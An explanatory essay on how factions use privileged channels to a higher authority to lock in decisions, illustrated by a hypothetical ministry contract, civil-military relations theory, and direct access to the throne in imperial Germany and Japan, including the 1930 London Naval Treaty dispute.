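# Privileged channels to higher authority: how factions use them to lock in decisions, and how such channels are kept accountable

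## What a privileged channel is and what accountable control means

A privileged channel is a route to a higher authority that is open to a few people and skips the normal chain of review. Such routes exist in armies, government departments and companies, and many of them are useful. They cause trouble when people use them to settle a matter before anyone likely to object has heard of it.

Suppose an official in a health ministry wants it to buy its patient-records system from a particular supplier, and several colleagues agree with her. The proposal would normally go to the ministry's lawyers and its budget office, both of which would probably object. Instead, she goes to the minister's private secretary, who gets her ten minutes with the minister late on Thursday, and the minister signs the proposal. On Friday the official signs a ten-year contract at 20 million a year. The lawyers and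 the budget office hear of it on Monday, when cancelling would already require the ministry to pay half of all remaining instalments.

The route through the private secretary's office is the privileged channel. The private secretary is a gatekeeper, a person who decides who sees the leader and when. The official and her colleagues are a faction, a group inside an organisation that pursues its own policy against that of other colleagues or superiors. Calling them a faction is not a judgment of their motives, since they may sincerely think their supplier is the best one, and they may be right.

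The accountable body is the cabinet, legislature, minister, board or regulator that must answer for a decision and can lose office, a lawsuit or an election over it. Here it is the minister, who will have to defend a contract in parliament after considering it for ten minutes. In other cases the channel leads to a leader who is not the accountable body. The chiefs of the Japanese army and navy, for example, used their right of direct access to report to the emperor without going through the cabinet.

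A decision is locked in when a later decision-maker who disagrees with it finds it too costly, too slow or unlawful to reverse. If a rival records system would have cost 15 million a year, choosing it before Friday would have saved the ministry 50 million over ten years. Two years later, a new minister who prefers the rival takes office. Keeping the contract for the remaining eight years would cost 160 million. Switching would cost 200 million, made up of 120 million for the rival system and a cancellation charge of 80 million. The new minister is free to cancel, but doing so would cost 40 million more than keeping the contract.

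Nobody likely to oppose the records contract saw it before the minister signed. *The Office of the Staff Secretary* (Tenpas and Hult, 2024) describes the sort of review that the official avoided. The staff secretary is the White House official who controls the papers going to and from the president. Before a proposal goes in, the office checks that lawyers have read it and that the options accurately reflect senior officials' views, and it circulates the draft to people with a stake in the matter. Jerry Jones, who held the post under Nixon and Ford, told an interviewer that the job was "to kill ideas". He sent each proposal to its "natural enemies", such as a Treasury idea to the Commerce Department, and if they found no flaw in it, the president could safely go ahead.

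### The right to be wrong

The theory of civilian control helps explain why a minister's signature is not enough to show that the minister made the decision and that nobody has grounds for complaint.

Civilian control is the rule that elected or lawfully appointed civilians decide policy for the armed forces. The political scientist Peter Feaver analyses it as a relation between a principal, who has the authority to decide, and an agent, who acts for the principal and usually knows more about the work. *A Primer on US Civil–Military Relations for National Security* places this relation in a longer chain, in which the public delegates authority to a government and the government delegates the use of force to the military.

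Feaver and Richard Kohn argue in *Civil-Military Relations in the United States* (2021) that politicians should prevail over more expert officers because voters chose them and can remove them, not because they are wiser. Civilians therefore have a "right to be wrong". The National Defense University includes the article in its course reader for senior officers. Eight former US defence secretaries and five former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff endorsed the same principle in an open letter, War on the Rocks' *To Support and Defend* (2022). They wrote that civilians have this right even when others have warned in advance that the policy is a mistake.

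Feaver and Kohn argue that a leader who has the right to choose wrongly must also be able to hear workable alternatives, and they object to advisers who hide or omit options to steer the choice. The health minister never got to consider the cheaper system because nobody told him about it. His successor has the same right to choose, but under the cancellation clause, reversing the decision would cost 80 million.

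Feaver's model also gives an account of when agents stray. As the Ashbrook Center's *Civilian Rumsfeld* summarises it, an agent either works, by doing what the principal wants, or shirks, by pursuing its own goals. Shirking includes outright disobedience, but also foot-dragging and leaks to the press that undercut a policy. The principal watches the agent less closely when watching costs more, and the less closely it watches, the less likely it is to catch the agent shirking. In a much simplified form, a self-interested agent shirks when

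*g > p × q × c*

where *g* is what the agent gains by getting its own way, *p* is the chance that the principal finds out, *q* is the chance that punishment follows, and *c* is what the punishment costs the agent. A privileged channel lowers *p*, because the colleagues who would have noticed are absent. It lowers *q* as well. The agent can produce the leader's signature, and a leader who punishes her has to admit that he signed without asking.

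The model treats the principal as a single person with a settled will, but real governments are not like that. In the United States, Feaver and Kohn point out, Congress is also a civilian master of the armed forces. Before confirming top officers, its committees make them promise under oath to give their personal professional opinion if asked. An officer who keeps that promise lawfully bypasses the president. The arrangement also tempts officers to play one master off against the other. Feaver and Kohn think that generations of politically skilled officers have learned to do so and that this has harmed policy.

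The two sides also disagree about how far the right to be wrong extends. American officers usually learn from Samuel Huntington's 1950s book *The Soldier and the State* that civilians decide whom to fight and soldiers decide how. Feaver and Kohn answer that the line between civilian and military matters is wherever civilian leaders put it at the time. In *Right or Wrong?*, Feaver (2025) judges his early theoretical work sounder as theory than as a guide to practice. Thirty years of American experience persuaded him that norms and trust matter a great deal, and that the right to be wrong strains the professionals who must live with it.

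### What carries over to a company

Civilian control applies to companies only by analogy, and the structure of the relationship carries over best. Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines accountability as a relationship in which an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Such a relationship doesn't require an election. A chief executive is accountable in this sense to a board that can dismiss her, and her company is accountable to a court that can award damages or a regulator that can impose a fine. The gap in knowledge carries over too, since directors who meet a few times a year know less about the business than its managers do, and a manager who briefs them alone has a great deal of control over what they know.

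The justification for obeying does not carry over, or at least not fully. Feaver and Kohn base the right to be wrong on the electorate, and no electorate chose the board. Shareholders, a founder or the previous directors may have chosen it. That seems enough to support a right to lose the owners' money, but it is much harder to see how it supports a right to impose serious risks on outsiders who had no say in choosing the directors. For those risks, the accountable body has to be a court or a regulator acting under public law.

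Resignation also works differently in the military than in a company. Feaver and Kohn argue that the most senior US officers should not resign in protest, because even the threat would push military preferences on elected leaders. This objection doesn't apply to company executives, because their resignations don't overrule voters.

*Against Fiduciary Constitutionalism* criticises legal scholars who interpret the US Constitution through fiduciary law, the private law that governs people who manage others' affairs. It argues that, among other faults, they misunderstand what fiduciary duties require and how the law enforces them.

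### Why organisations keep direct routes open

An organisation that closed every direct route would be slower and worse informed, because some matters cannot wait for a full round of comments and others would leak during one. Tenpas and Hult record that in George H.W. Bush's White House, certain national security papers and other highly confidential matters reached the president more directly, through the national security adviser. Some review remained. When a paper arrived with a restriction on who could see it, the staff secretary sometimes telephoned the sender to ask whether another official should know about it.

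Speed and secrecy disadvantage people outside the small circle. According to the Center for Presidential Transition (2025), Donald Trump's team kept the transition before his second term small and insular to prevent leaks and decide quickly. Far fewer members than usual obtained security clearances, and ordinary members could see little of what other parts of the team were doing.

A direct route is also useful for bad news. A middle manager whose project is failing has an obvious motive to soften the report, and so does the manager's boss. Gatekeepers can also shut out news without meaning any harm. The White House Transition Project (2024), which collects the experience of past White House staff for their successors, reports that Donald Regan guarded Ronald Reagan so closely as chief of staff that the president's friends had to go public to reach him. *The President's Chief of Staff* counts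 Regan among four domineering chiefs of staff, from Sherman Adams under Eisenhower to John Sununu under the first President Bush. All four resigned under some degree of pressure, and the paper recommends that a chief of staff act as a neutral broker instead.

Auditors also need a direct route, because the managers whose accounts they check could edit or withhold their findings if every report had to go through them. Inspectors general, who investigate US government agencies from the inside, are the best-known officials with such a route.

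A leader who hears a warning or an audit finding in private can send it out for comment the next day with nothing lost. But if the leader is asked in private to sign a decision, it may take effect before any comments arrive. Urgency can explain why reviewers saw a decision late, but it rarely explains why they never saw it, and it does not explain why the decision has a ten-year term.

### Four questions to ask of a direct route

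Since the same open door can serve a whistleblower in the morning and a faction in the afternoon, the existence of a privileged channel settles very little. Four questions bring out the differences:

1. Who knows that the channel exists?
2. Who else hears what passes through it?
3. What record does it leave?
4. What would it cost the accountable body to reverse the result?

Knowledge of the channel matters because people can correct only for influence they know about. In the early months of Trump's first term, according to the White House Transition Project, more than a dozen aides could see the president in the Oval Office without asking or telling the chief of staff. That left the staff system weak, but an aide who knew a rival had just seen the president could go in next. The health ministry's lawyers could not respond in this way because they did not know about the channel.

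White House practice varies a good deal on who else hears what the president is told. The first President Bush had an aide from the chief of staff's office in his meetings unless the schedule listed them as private, and Reagan made a habit of telling his staff when he had met someone alone. Under George W. Bush, information flowed unevenly. In an oral history from the Miller Center's *By no means the malevolent force he was painted out to be*, one participant recalls that colleagues elsewhere did not see a memo written for Vice President Dick Cheney, although its writers saw what those colleagues were giving the president. The participant insists this was by design but not nefarious. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, remembers the effect as two national security councils and a great deal of confusion.

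Records allow someone to reconstruct a decision afterwards. A staff secretary's cover memo tells the president who has seen a proposal and what each of them recommends. The White House Transition Project offers a simple test for "end runs" around the system, which is whether papers turn up in the president's outbox that never went through the inbox. This test only catches end runs made on paper. James Baker, Reagan's first chief of staff, worried more about "oh-by-the-way decisions", which a president makes on the spot after an aide or cabinet member pulls him aside at the end of a meeting.

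How hard a decision is to reverse probably deserves the most weight. *Introduction: An Interactionist View of Accountability* notes that accountability mostly happens after the event, when the actor explains and the forum debates and judges. Late questions can still change the outcome if the decision is easy to undo, but if a contract is locked in, the forum can punish the official and still be bound by it.

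A staffing decision in 1985 involved little openness but was easy to reverse. Baker, then Reagan's chief of staff, and Regan, then treasury secretary, agreed to swap jobs and worked out the details with Michael Deaver, an aide with unusual influence over Reagan, without consulting the president. The Los Angeles Times' *Delegates Authority* reported that Reagan approved the swap without agonising when Deaver proposed it. Hardly anyone had a chance to object, but a president can replace a chief of staff at any time, and Regan eventually left.

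### Lobbying, disobeying and binding others

People who complain that someone "went over our heads" may mean any of three different acts. One is lobbying a leader, which means trying to change the leader's mind. Within an organisation this is ordinary and often a duty. Feaver and Kohn approve of officers who speak up in private, within the chain of command and before the decision. They disapprove of officers who speak out by taking their case to the press or to influential people with access to the press, because this puts pressure on the president without telling him anything new.

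Disobeying a leader means failing to do what the leader has decided, and it can be quiet, as when officials delay an order until it no longer matters. Brooks and Pion-Berlin (2022), in *Slow Rolls, Shoulder-Taps, and Coups*, sort the tactics of military dissent into domestic-political, bureaucratic, coercive and organisational ones, according to how each affects a leader's decision. Ingber (2018), in *Bureaucratic Resistance and the National Security State*, finds that modern accounts of civilian officials who resist a president tend towards one of two extremes, treating the bureaucracy as either an unaccountable "deep state" or a welcome constraint on an overly powerful executive.

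That dispute does not apply to the health official, because she disobeyed nobody. She used the minister's authority to bind other people: the budget office that must find the money, the lawyers who must now defend the contract, and the next minister. If she had signed on the Wednesday and gone to the minister on the Thursday, she would have given him a *fait accompli*, an action taken before approval that the superior can only accept or take the trouble to undo.

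Acting with a leader's authority is normal when the leader has granted it openly. *Strategic Subdelegation* gives the example of an associate administrator at the US agency that regulates vehicle safety. A 1985 grant lets this official "exercise the powers and perform the duties of the Administrator" on safety, fuel-economy and anti-theft standards, and the official has used it to withdraw proposed rules and postpone stricter ones. Carmakers and road-safety campaigners who dislike the results can read the grant in the published federal regulations and the decisions in the government's official journal, and can object to the administrator, who answers for both.

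## Legal rights of direct access: the German and Japanese armed forces

In imperial Germany and imperial Japan, senior officers had a right to report to the monarch without going through a minister. Ministers knew who had this right, and some had it themselves, whereas the health official's ten minutes on a Thursday were secret. But on questions of military command, ministers often did not hear what the officers had told the monarch, and the order that followed did not need a minister's signature.

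### Germany: the personal report to the Kaiser

Germans called such a report an *Immediatvortrag*, and a post that carried the right to make one an *Immediatstelle*. Mombauer's *Helmuth von Moltke and the Origins of the First World War* traces how the number of these posts grew. In the empire's early years, only the Prussian minister of war and the generals commanding the army corps had the right. The chief of the General Staff, which planned Germany's campaigns, originally had to send his proposals through the minister. The elder Helmuth von Moltke, as chief, once complained that his superiors sometimes demanded his opinion without warning and at other times did not tell him what they had already decided. His victories in the wars of unification made him too important to treat this way, and he later obtained a permanent right of access. Under Wilhelm II, who reigned from 1888 to 1918, the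 number of such posts rose well above its level under his grandfather.

The right of direct access mattered most on questions of command, because the constitution let the Kaiser decide these without any minister. His power of command, the *Kommandogewalt*, covered training, discipline, promotions and the use of troops. Orders on the army's size, equipment or budget had to be countersigned by the chancellor or the minister of war, who thereby took responsibility for them. Declaring war and making peace also needed the chancellor's countersignature.

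A general with access could therefore raise a proposal about command directly with the Kaiser at an audience. If the Kaiser agreed, his personal military office prepared the order, which took effect without a countersignature. The minister of war could not block it by refusing to sign, and he might not have known about the audience. Wilhelm once moved an infantry brigade to Berlin to deal with civil unrest without consulting his minister of war or his chancellor.

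The minister of war had especially awkward conflicts of duty. As a general he had sworn to obey the Kaiser, but as a Prussian minister he had to object to any order that conflicted with the constitution. If he could not reconcile the two, he could only resign. He also had to defend the military budget in the Reichstag, the elected parliament. The crown had gradually confined his ministry to administration because a minister who both commanded troops and answered to the Reichstag might have given parliament a say in command. Franz von Wandel, a senior official in the ministry, wrote in his diary that the minister's job would be the death of him. The post changed hands more often than any other influential position in the army.

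#### The Military Cabinet

The Military Cabinet, a small staff of officers, prepared the Kaiser's orders. It had begun as the personnel department of the Ministry of War, but once independent it answered only to the monarch. It recommended candidates for every officer's post, and the Kaiser could appoint, promote or demote officers without a minister's countersignature. Its chief travelled with the Kaiser and attended other officers' audiences, so he had direct access himself and saw how others used theirs.

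The constitution made no provision for the Military Cabinet, and critics feared that it was becoming a shadow government. Mombauer quotes the constitutional historian Ernst Huber's remark that a body without a defined area of competence "is potentially responsible for everything". In practice, however, the Cabinet had no say over operations, and Wilhelm sometimes ignored its advice even on appointments. He made the younger Helmuth von Moltke, the first Moltke's nephew, chief of the General Staff even though the head of the Military Cabinet threatened to resign over it.

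The right of direct access did not guarantee a private conversation. A relative of Alfred von Schlieffen, the chief of the General Staff, complained that the minister of war and the chief of the Military Cabinet had always been present when Schlieffen reported to the Kaiser. Schlieffen's predecessor, Alfred von Waldersee, saw the Kaiser alone, and so did his successor, the younger Moltke. All three had the same formal right, but Waldersee and Moltke were also the Kaiser's friends. When Schlieffen reported, the minister could hear a proposal and object immediately, though he could not veto it.

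Waldersee's career shows that a private channel to the Kaiser could give an officer great influence but little protection. He wanted to reduce the Ministry of War to an administrative office, so he arranged for the Kaiser to appoint a new minister, Julius von Verdy du Vernois, after checking that Verdy would not object to the change. Verdy began objecting within months, and the Kaiser replaced him. Waldersee then criticised the Kaiser's performance at the army manoeuvres and was soon transferred to command an army corps away from Berlin.

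Wilhelm kept so many direct routes open to divide authority among generals who competed for his favour, which prevented any one of them from standing between him and the army. He abolished the navy's single central command for the same reason. His aides-de-camp, who saw him almost daily, also brought him political news, and he decided whether to share it with the chancellor. Friedrich von Holstein, a senior diplomat, compared the aides to "an organized secondary government".

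#### The chancellor and the generals in wartime

The chancellor directed foreign and domestic policy and had his own access to the Kaiser, but he had almost no authority over the armed forces. 1914-1918-online's *Civilian and Military Power (Germany)* (2020) explains that only the Kaiser could coordinate the civilian and military sides, because Germany had no committee above them. In 1914 the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, knew that the army planned to march through neutral Belgium, but the younger Moltke did not tell him that it also planned a surprise attack on Liège at the very start. The government therefore had much less time for diplomacy than it thought.

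During the war, civilian and military leaders repeatedly asked the Kaiser to settle their disputes, including one over whether submarines should sink merchant ships without warning. The navy's leaders favored this, but Chancellor Bethmann Hollweg feared it would bring the United States into the war. The navy began such attacks in February 1915, and Germany suspended them that September after the sinking of the passenger ship *Lusitania* killed many Americans. The army and navy agreed in January 1916 that civilians should have no say in the matter, but in April the Kaiser sided with the chancellor. At the end of the year Germany made an unsuccessful peace offer, and Bethmann Hollweg lost the Kaiser's support. He gave way to the generals at a meeting on 9 January 1917. Unrestricted attacks resumed on 1 February, and the United States soon broke off relations.

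By then Field Marshal Paul von Hindenburg and General Erich Ludendorff led the army. That March, against the chancellor's express wishes, its press office prepared a public statement on the division between military and civilian leadership. In a letter to Hindenburg on 21 March, *Civil-Military Tensions*, Bethmann Hollweg (1917) proposed different wording in which the chancellor took all political responsibility, as the constitution required. He wrote that the army command's part in past decisions should remain an internal matter. He also denied having accused Hindenburg of undermining the Kaiser's command, and regretted that his political enemies were using the field marshal's authority against the civilian leadership.

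The editors who published the letter say in their introduction that both camps sought to influence the Kaiser for their own purposes. The submarine dispute is better evidence of that, since neither man asks the Kaiser for anything in the letter. The letter does show the chancellor's position as the accountable official. He was prepared to answer in public for decisions he had not fully controlled, and he was very polite to the general who had helped make them.

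Four months later, Hindenburg and Ludendorff threatened to resign unless the Kaiser dismissed Bethmann Hollweg. The chancellor, who had also lost support in the Reichstag, offered his resignation the same day, and the Kaiser accepted it.

### Japan: the right of supreme command

Japan created a separate Army General Staff on the German model in December 1878, at the urging of an army officer who had served as an attaché in Prussia. One aim was to keep the army out of party politics and loyal to the emperor rather than to a prime minister. The staff took over operations and planning, while the army ministry kept administration and supply. Tamura (2010), in *戦争論の系譜（2）*, a study of independent military command, points out that the staff was created eleven years before Japan had a constitution.

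Three articles of the Meiji Constitution of 1889 shaped the later disputes. Article 11 gave the emperor supreme command of the army and navy, and Article 12 gave him the power to determine their organisation and peacetime strength. Article 55 made ministers of state responsible for the advice they gave him. Yanaga (1941), in *The Military and the Government in Japan*, observes that neither Article 11 nor Article 12 guaranteed the armed forces' independence. A lawyer reading only the text could reasonably conclude that ministers were responsible for advice on military command, just as they were for advice on taxes or schools.

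The independence came from ordinances and custom. The General Staff ordinance of 1878 separated command from the army ministry, and in 1893 the navy's general staff took over operations from the navy ministry. The cabinet ordinance of 1889 allowed officers to take matters of military secrecy and command straight to the emperor. Unless the emperor referred such a matter to the cabinet, the army or navy minister only had to report it to the prime minister. Officials and most constitutional scholars then treated command as an exception to Article 55. *明治憲法における「国務」と「統帥」* (Arakuni, 2013), a doctoral thesis on state affairs and military command, records their reasons. Some drew on German theorists, who held that war lay outside domestic law and that an army had to respond to the enemy faster than ministers could check its orders. Sasaki Sōichi instead relied on customary law that had developed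 since the constitution took effect.

Japanese writers called the emperor's power over the forces *tōsuiken*, the right of supreme command. A direct report on a matter of command was called *iaku jōsō*, literally a report to the throne from behind the curtains of a field headquarters. The chief of staff requested an audience and explained a plan or an order. If the emperor approved, the staff issued the order in his name. The prime minister could not object because his advice was not needed, and he might not know about the audience until it was over. Yanaga's list of those with direct access includes the two chiefs of staff, the army and navy ministers, the supreme war councillors, and the commanders of divisions and fleets. Private records preserve some of what they reported. Tamura studies the reports in *日米開戦前の御前会議と帷幄上奏に関する書誌的研究*, using the diary of Nara Takeji, the emperor's chief aide-de-camp.

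Only the emperor stood above both the cabinet and the military staffs. But he could hardly settle their disagreements himself, because the constitutional system protected him from blame on the understanding that he would not rule by his own will. Arakuni argues that the *genrō*, the elder statesmen who had founded the Meiji state, had settled these disagreements for him. The constitution did not mention the *genrō*, and nobody replaced them when they died.

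Lawyers could usually say whether an order to a fleet was a matter of command, but Article 12 caused them more trouble. A decision on how many ships to build was part of the budget and also determined how the navy could fight. In May 1930 the army compared four ways of reading the constitution:

| Who supported the reading | Command (Article 11) | Organisation and strength (Article 12) |
|---|---|---|
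| Nakano Tomio, a legal scholar | Ministers advise the emperor and answer for it | Ministers advise the emperor and answer for it |
| Minobe Tatsukichi, a legal scholar | Outside the cabinet's responsibility | The cabinet decides alone |
| The army | Outside the cabinet's responsibility | Cabinet and staff must agree wherever the matter also affects command |
| Nobody the army endorsed; it thought the reading too rigid | Outside the cabinet's responsibility | The army and navy ministers advise, and other ministers may not interfere |

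The army's own reading sounds cooperative, and the army praised the arrangement as a particular beauty of the Japanese system, but if both sides have to agree, either can block a decision by refusing. The army had compared these readings because the navy was in the middle of such a disagreement.

### The London Naval Treaty dispute

At the Washington conference of 1921 and 1922, Japan accepted a limit on battleships of 60 per cent of the British or American total. Katō Kanji, a naval officer in the delegation, had argued fiercely for 70 per cent. By 1930 he was an admiral and chief of the Naval General Staff. His deputy, Suetsugu Nobumasa, had also been at Washington and agreed with him. A new conference in London was to limit cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and neither man intended to accept a 60 per cent limit again.

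They had professional reasons for their position. *加藤寛治*, the National Institute for Defense Studies' introduction to Katō's surviving papers, describes a memorandum that his staff wrote in December 1929. Japan had long relied on its remoteness, which made it difficult to attack. The memorandum argued that fast, long-range cruisers of about 10,000 tons were removing this advantage, and that Japan needed 70 per cent as much tonnage in these ships as the United States had.

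The government of Hamaguchi Osachi began with much the same position. According to the National Diet Library's *London Naval Conference*, the cabinet resolved in November 1929 to demand 70 per cent of the American tonnage, both in heavy cruisers and overall, and to keep 78,000 tons of submarines. The United States objected strongly, and the compromise gave Japan 69.75 per cent overall but only about 60 per cent in heavy cruisers. Hamaguchi decided to accept it because he wanted to save money and keep good relations with Britain and the United States. The navy ministry agreed with him, but the Naval General Staff did not.

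Navy officers had some reason to feel bypassed. The civilian delegates in London had worked towards the compromise without fully consulting the naval specialists present. Even the navy minister, Takarabe Takeshi, himself a delegate, had not known everything they were doing.

#### Katō's delayed audience

Katō used his right of direct access to ask for an audience with the emperor before the cabinet's instructions went to London, hoping to advise against them. Suzuki Kantarō, the grand chamberlain, is usually credited with putting him off. Suzuki was himself an admiral and had preceded Katō as chief of the Naval General Staff. On 1 April the cabinet approved its reply and submitted it to the emperor, according to a cable sent from Tokyo that day and held in the newspaper archive Papers Past. Katō had his audience on 2 April, after the emperor had received the cabinet's advice and the instructions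 had been sent.

The American magazine Time reported that Katō had bypassed the entire cabinet, and that there were rumours in Tokyo of a review of the whole compromise. Japan still signed the treaty on 22 April.

Suzuki's gatekeeping helped the cabinet, the accountable body, on this occasion. If Katō had gone first, the emperor would have received the cabinet's proposal just after his chief naval adviser had urged him to reject it. The delay is still uncomfortable, because a military adviser is supposed to give his warnings before the decision, and Suzuki made sure that the emperor heard this one afterwards. It is easier to defend because Prime Minister Hamaguchi knew the navy's objections well and had decided against them.

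#### The charge against the cabinet

Katō's supporters now argued that the cabinet had violated the emperor's right of supreme command by fixing the size of the navy against the advice of his chief of staff. They relied on an internal rule. *Interpreting the Meiji Constitution* notes that the Naval General Staff's regulations required its consent to decisions on the navy's size. But Yamanashi Katsunoshin, then the vice-minister of the navy, later said that by custom the ministry and the staff tried to agree among themselves, and the minister alone advised the emperor and answered for the decision. Yamanashi also recalled that before the dispute the navy had never studied the constitutional question and had no interest in it.

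The Seiyūkai, the main opposition party, had lost the February 1930 election badly and saw the dispute as a way to bring down the government. The army staff feared that a cabinet that could cut the navy over the naval staff's objections would cut the army next, so it encouraged the naval staff to resist. Arakuni concludes that the party and the army deliberately pushed the naval staff into a political fight. The accusation that politicians had insulted the emperor also suited mass politics, because voters who did not care about cruiser tonnage could understand it.

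Hamaguchi held firm. He had a parliamentary majority and the support of most newspapers and of Saionji Kinmochi, the last surviving *genrō*. *Time* reported that 15,000 people cheered Wakatsuki Reijirō, the chief delegate, when he landed at Kobe, and that the emperor sent him a cask of sake. Hamaguchi used Minobe's theory of the constitution against his critics. When the Privy Council, an unelected body that advised the emperor on treaties, tried to resist, Hamaguchi threatened to dismiss its leaders. Japan ratified the treaty on 2 October 1930.

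The Naval General Staff won something from the argument. After an admiral mediated, the navy issued an internal order that decisions on naval strength would follow existing custom and that the minister and the chief of staff "should" agree on them. Arakuni points out that the order did not specify who made the final decision or what to do when the two disagreed. Katō left his post in June but remained on active service as a military councillor, so he could keep working against the treaty before it was ratified.

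On 14 November a right-wing gunman shot Hamaguchi at Tokyo Station. While the prime minister was recovering, his foreign minister, Shidehara Kijūrō, told parliament that the emperor's ratification proved the treaty was safe. According to Papers Past's *London Naval Treaty*, opposition members accused Shidehara of making the emperor responsible for a political act, and some tried to assault him. His argument was a poor one because the government had spent months insisting that the cabinet was responsible for the decision. Hamaguchi died of his injuries in August 1931.

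### Did direct access cause military dominance?

Many Japanese blamed the right of supreme command for the wars that followed. In February 1946 a government committee sent the American occupation authorities a plan for revising the constitution, with a note that traced Japan's "terrible errors and disasters" to the rule that command was not an affair of state and that the forces were outside the cabinet's control. Chien (2024), in *日本明治時期軍事制度發展之研究*, a study of Meiji military institutions, also considers the right inseparable from the later growth of military power. The novelist Shiba Ryōtarō compared the army, sheltered by this right, to a wild and murderous monster from Chinese mythology that eats gold.

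Danny Orbach, a historian of the Japanese army, borrows Shiba's monster for the title of a chapter, *Gold-Eating Monsters*, but he thinks the prerogative became a "bogeyman" that people could blame for every disaster from early Meiji to 1945. He examines the reforms of 1878 and the motives behind them, and he does find serious flaws in the system. It left the armed forces independent of every civilian institution except the throne, which he argues created conditions that favoured later insubordination. This claim is more limited than the popular one, because such conditions do not determine when officers will disobey or whether they will succeed.

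Orbach's *Curse on this Country* describes officers who staged coups and launched military operations abroad in defiance of both the government and the high command. The army's top generals had direct access to the emperor, yet their own subordinates ignored them. This is a further difficulty for the popular view, because a rule that freed the high command from the cabinet cannot by itself explain why the high command lost control too. The rule may still have contributed, since officers who had learned to appeal to the emperor against his ministers could just as easily appeal to him against his generals.

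The naval dispute is a useful test because the relevant constitutional articles stayed the same while the outcome changed. In 1930 a chief of staff used his right of access but failed to stop the cabinet. Within a few years, cabinets could no longer resist in the same way. Three things had changed greatly by then.

Violence had removed several of the people most able to resist. After Hamaguchi's death, young naval officers murdered another prime minister, Inukai Tsuyoshi, in May 1932. In February 1936 rebel troops killed two former prime ministers and tried to kill others, including Suzuki. The attackers needed no legal right of access, although the accusation that ministers had wronged the emperor helped make those ministers targets.

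Public opinion had also shifted, and the crowds and newspapers that had supported disarmament in 1930 mostly backed the army after the Manchurian crisis of 1931. The cabinet had used its popularity to outlast the admirals, but it had no similar advantage over the generals, who were popular themselves.

The parties had helped to weaken themselves. In 1922 the lower house had passed a bill to let civilians serve as army and navy ministers, though it never became law. In 1930 the Seiyūkai, trying to defeat a rival party, defended the naval staff's prerogative. When nationalists attacked Minobe's theory in 1935, the government first defended the theory and then gave in, banning his books and renouncing the interpretation Hamaguchi had used.

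The navy had other weaknesses. In *大正期における海相財部彪と機関科士官の待遇問題*, Yamaguchi studies Takarabe's earlier career and asks why he could not control the navy in 1930. Six years before the conference, Takarabe had tried to win over the navy's engineering officers by improving their treatment. He angered the more powerful line officers, who commanded the ships, and failed to gain the engineers' support. A stronger minister might have contained the quarrel even with Katō's right of access unchanged.

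Direct access to the emperor had given Katō's side a constitutional argument in 1930, but it eventually won control of the navy through appointments and staff rules. Watanabe (2019), in *昭和初年における海軍条約派の退潮*, describes how it forced the officers who had supported the treaty, including Yamanashi, out of active service from 1933. *｢大角人事｣再考* connects this purge with changes to the Naval General Staff's rules in the same year. By then Prince Fushimi, a member of the imperial family, was chief of the naval staff, and Suetsugu soon commanded the Combined Fleet.

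In Germany, Erich von Falkenhayn, who led the General Staff from 1914 to 1916, had the same access to the Kaiser as Hindenburg. He kept the chancellor out of military matters but, according to 1914-1918-online, mostly accepted civilian primacy in political ones. Hindenburg and Ludendorff, however, intervened in almost everything. They were national heroes, the Kaiser had become passive, and the Reichstag had approved every war loan, although it could have refused. By late 1917 the submarine campaign was failing and the Reichstag had become more assertive. It forced out the weak chancellor whom the generals had chosen, and they were not consulted about his successor, even though they still had access to the Kaiser.

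The cases suggest that direct access alone was not enough to cause military dominance. But it does explain how little the responsible ministers knew, which violence and popularity do not. In August 1937, as fighting with China spread, a minister asked at a meeting of Prime Minister Konoe Fumimaro's cabinet how far the army meant to advance. The navy minister said that it would stop between the Yongding River and the city of Baoding. The army minister, Sugiyama Hajime, angrily asked him what he meant by saying such a thing "in a place like this". Konoe had not known the answer either. The story comes from Konoe himself, who had good reason to exaggerate his helplessness, so Arakuni treats it with some caution.

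Sugiyama defended the same separation in 1944, this time against a general, Tōjō Hideki. Tōjō was already prime minister and army minister, and he wanted to become chief of the Army General Staff as well so that one person could coordinate the war. Sugiyama, who held that post, protested to the emperor. He argued that Articles 11 and 12 kept command apart from administration, and that combining them in one man would return Japan to the days of the shoguns, the military rulers whom the Meiji reformers had overthrown. Tōjō took the post anyway and gave it up five months later.

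## How a decision won through direct access is made hard to reverse

A leader who agrees to something in a private audience can change his mind a week later, and his successor may never have agreed to it. A faction that wins this way therefore has reason to hurry. If it can spend the money, move the troops or pass the law before anyone reconsiders, people who would have refused at the start may have good reasons to continue with it.

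### The arithmetic of reversal

Suppose a project costs 100 and will be worth 60 when it is finished. It would lose 40, so it is not worth starting, but a faction starts it anyway. An opponent takes charge after the faction has spent 50, which she cannot recover. Finishing the project costs another 50 and yields 60, which leaves her 10 better off than stopping, so she finishes it.

She is not committing the sunk-cost fallacy, the mistake of continuing because of what one has already spent. She ignores the first 50 completely. The project has become worth finishing because less of its cost remains. In general, if a project costs *C* and is worth *V*, the faction has already spent *s*, and cancelling brings a penalty of *k*, even an opponent will finish it when

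*V > C − s − k*

With no penalty, this happens once spending passes 40. A contract clause that charges 30 for cancellation lowers the threshold to 10.

The delay caused by switching projects can also make a decision hard to reverse. Suppose the opponent has a rival project that costs 50 and is worth 70, and she can choose only one of the two projects. Switching gains her 20 and finishing the old project gains her 10, so she switches. But if the organisation would lose 15 while it waited for the rival project, switching gains her only 5, so she keeps the project she opposed.

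With the same figures, the lock-in would fail if she could sell the half-built project for 25. It would also fail if she had arrived when only 20 had been spent, because finishing would then cost another 80. A privileged channel helps the faction by keeping people like her away until more than 40 has been spent.

### Insulating a policy from successors

In political science, insulation means officials protecting a policy from their successors. The political scientist Terry Moe used the idea to explain why so many government agencies look badly designed. According to *Electoral Competition, Political Uncertainty and Policy Insulation* (de Figueiredo, 2001), Moe starts from the fact that a group in power can build any agency it likes but does not own it, so its opponents may win the next election, inherit the agency and wreck it.

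The group therefore adds protections while it can. It writes detailed rules about what the agency must do and how, and it hires professionals, who tend to defend their own autonomy. It also limits political oversight, puts the agency in a friendly part of the government and gives the courts a larger role. These protections also hinder the group itself, and Moe argues that it would never choose them on technical grounds.

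Successors could in principle remove the protections, but Moe argues that this is difficult in the United States because a repeal is itself a law, and many people can block a law. Moe and his co-author Caldwell point out that a parliamentary system lacks this obstacle, since the next majority can repeal a statute about as easily as the last one passed it.

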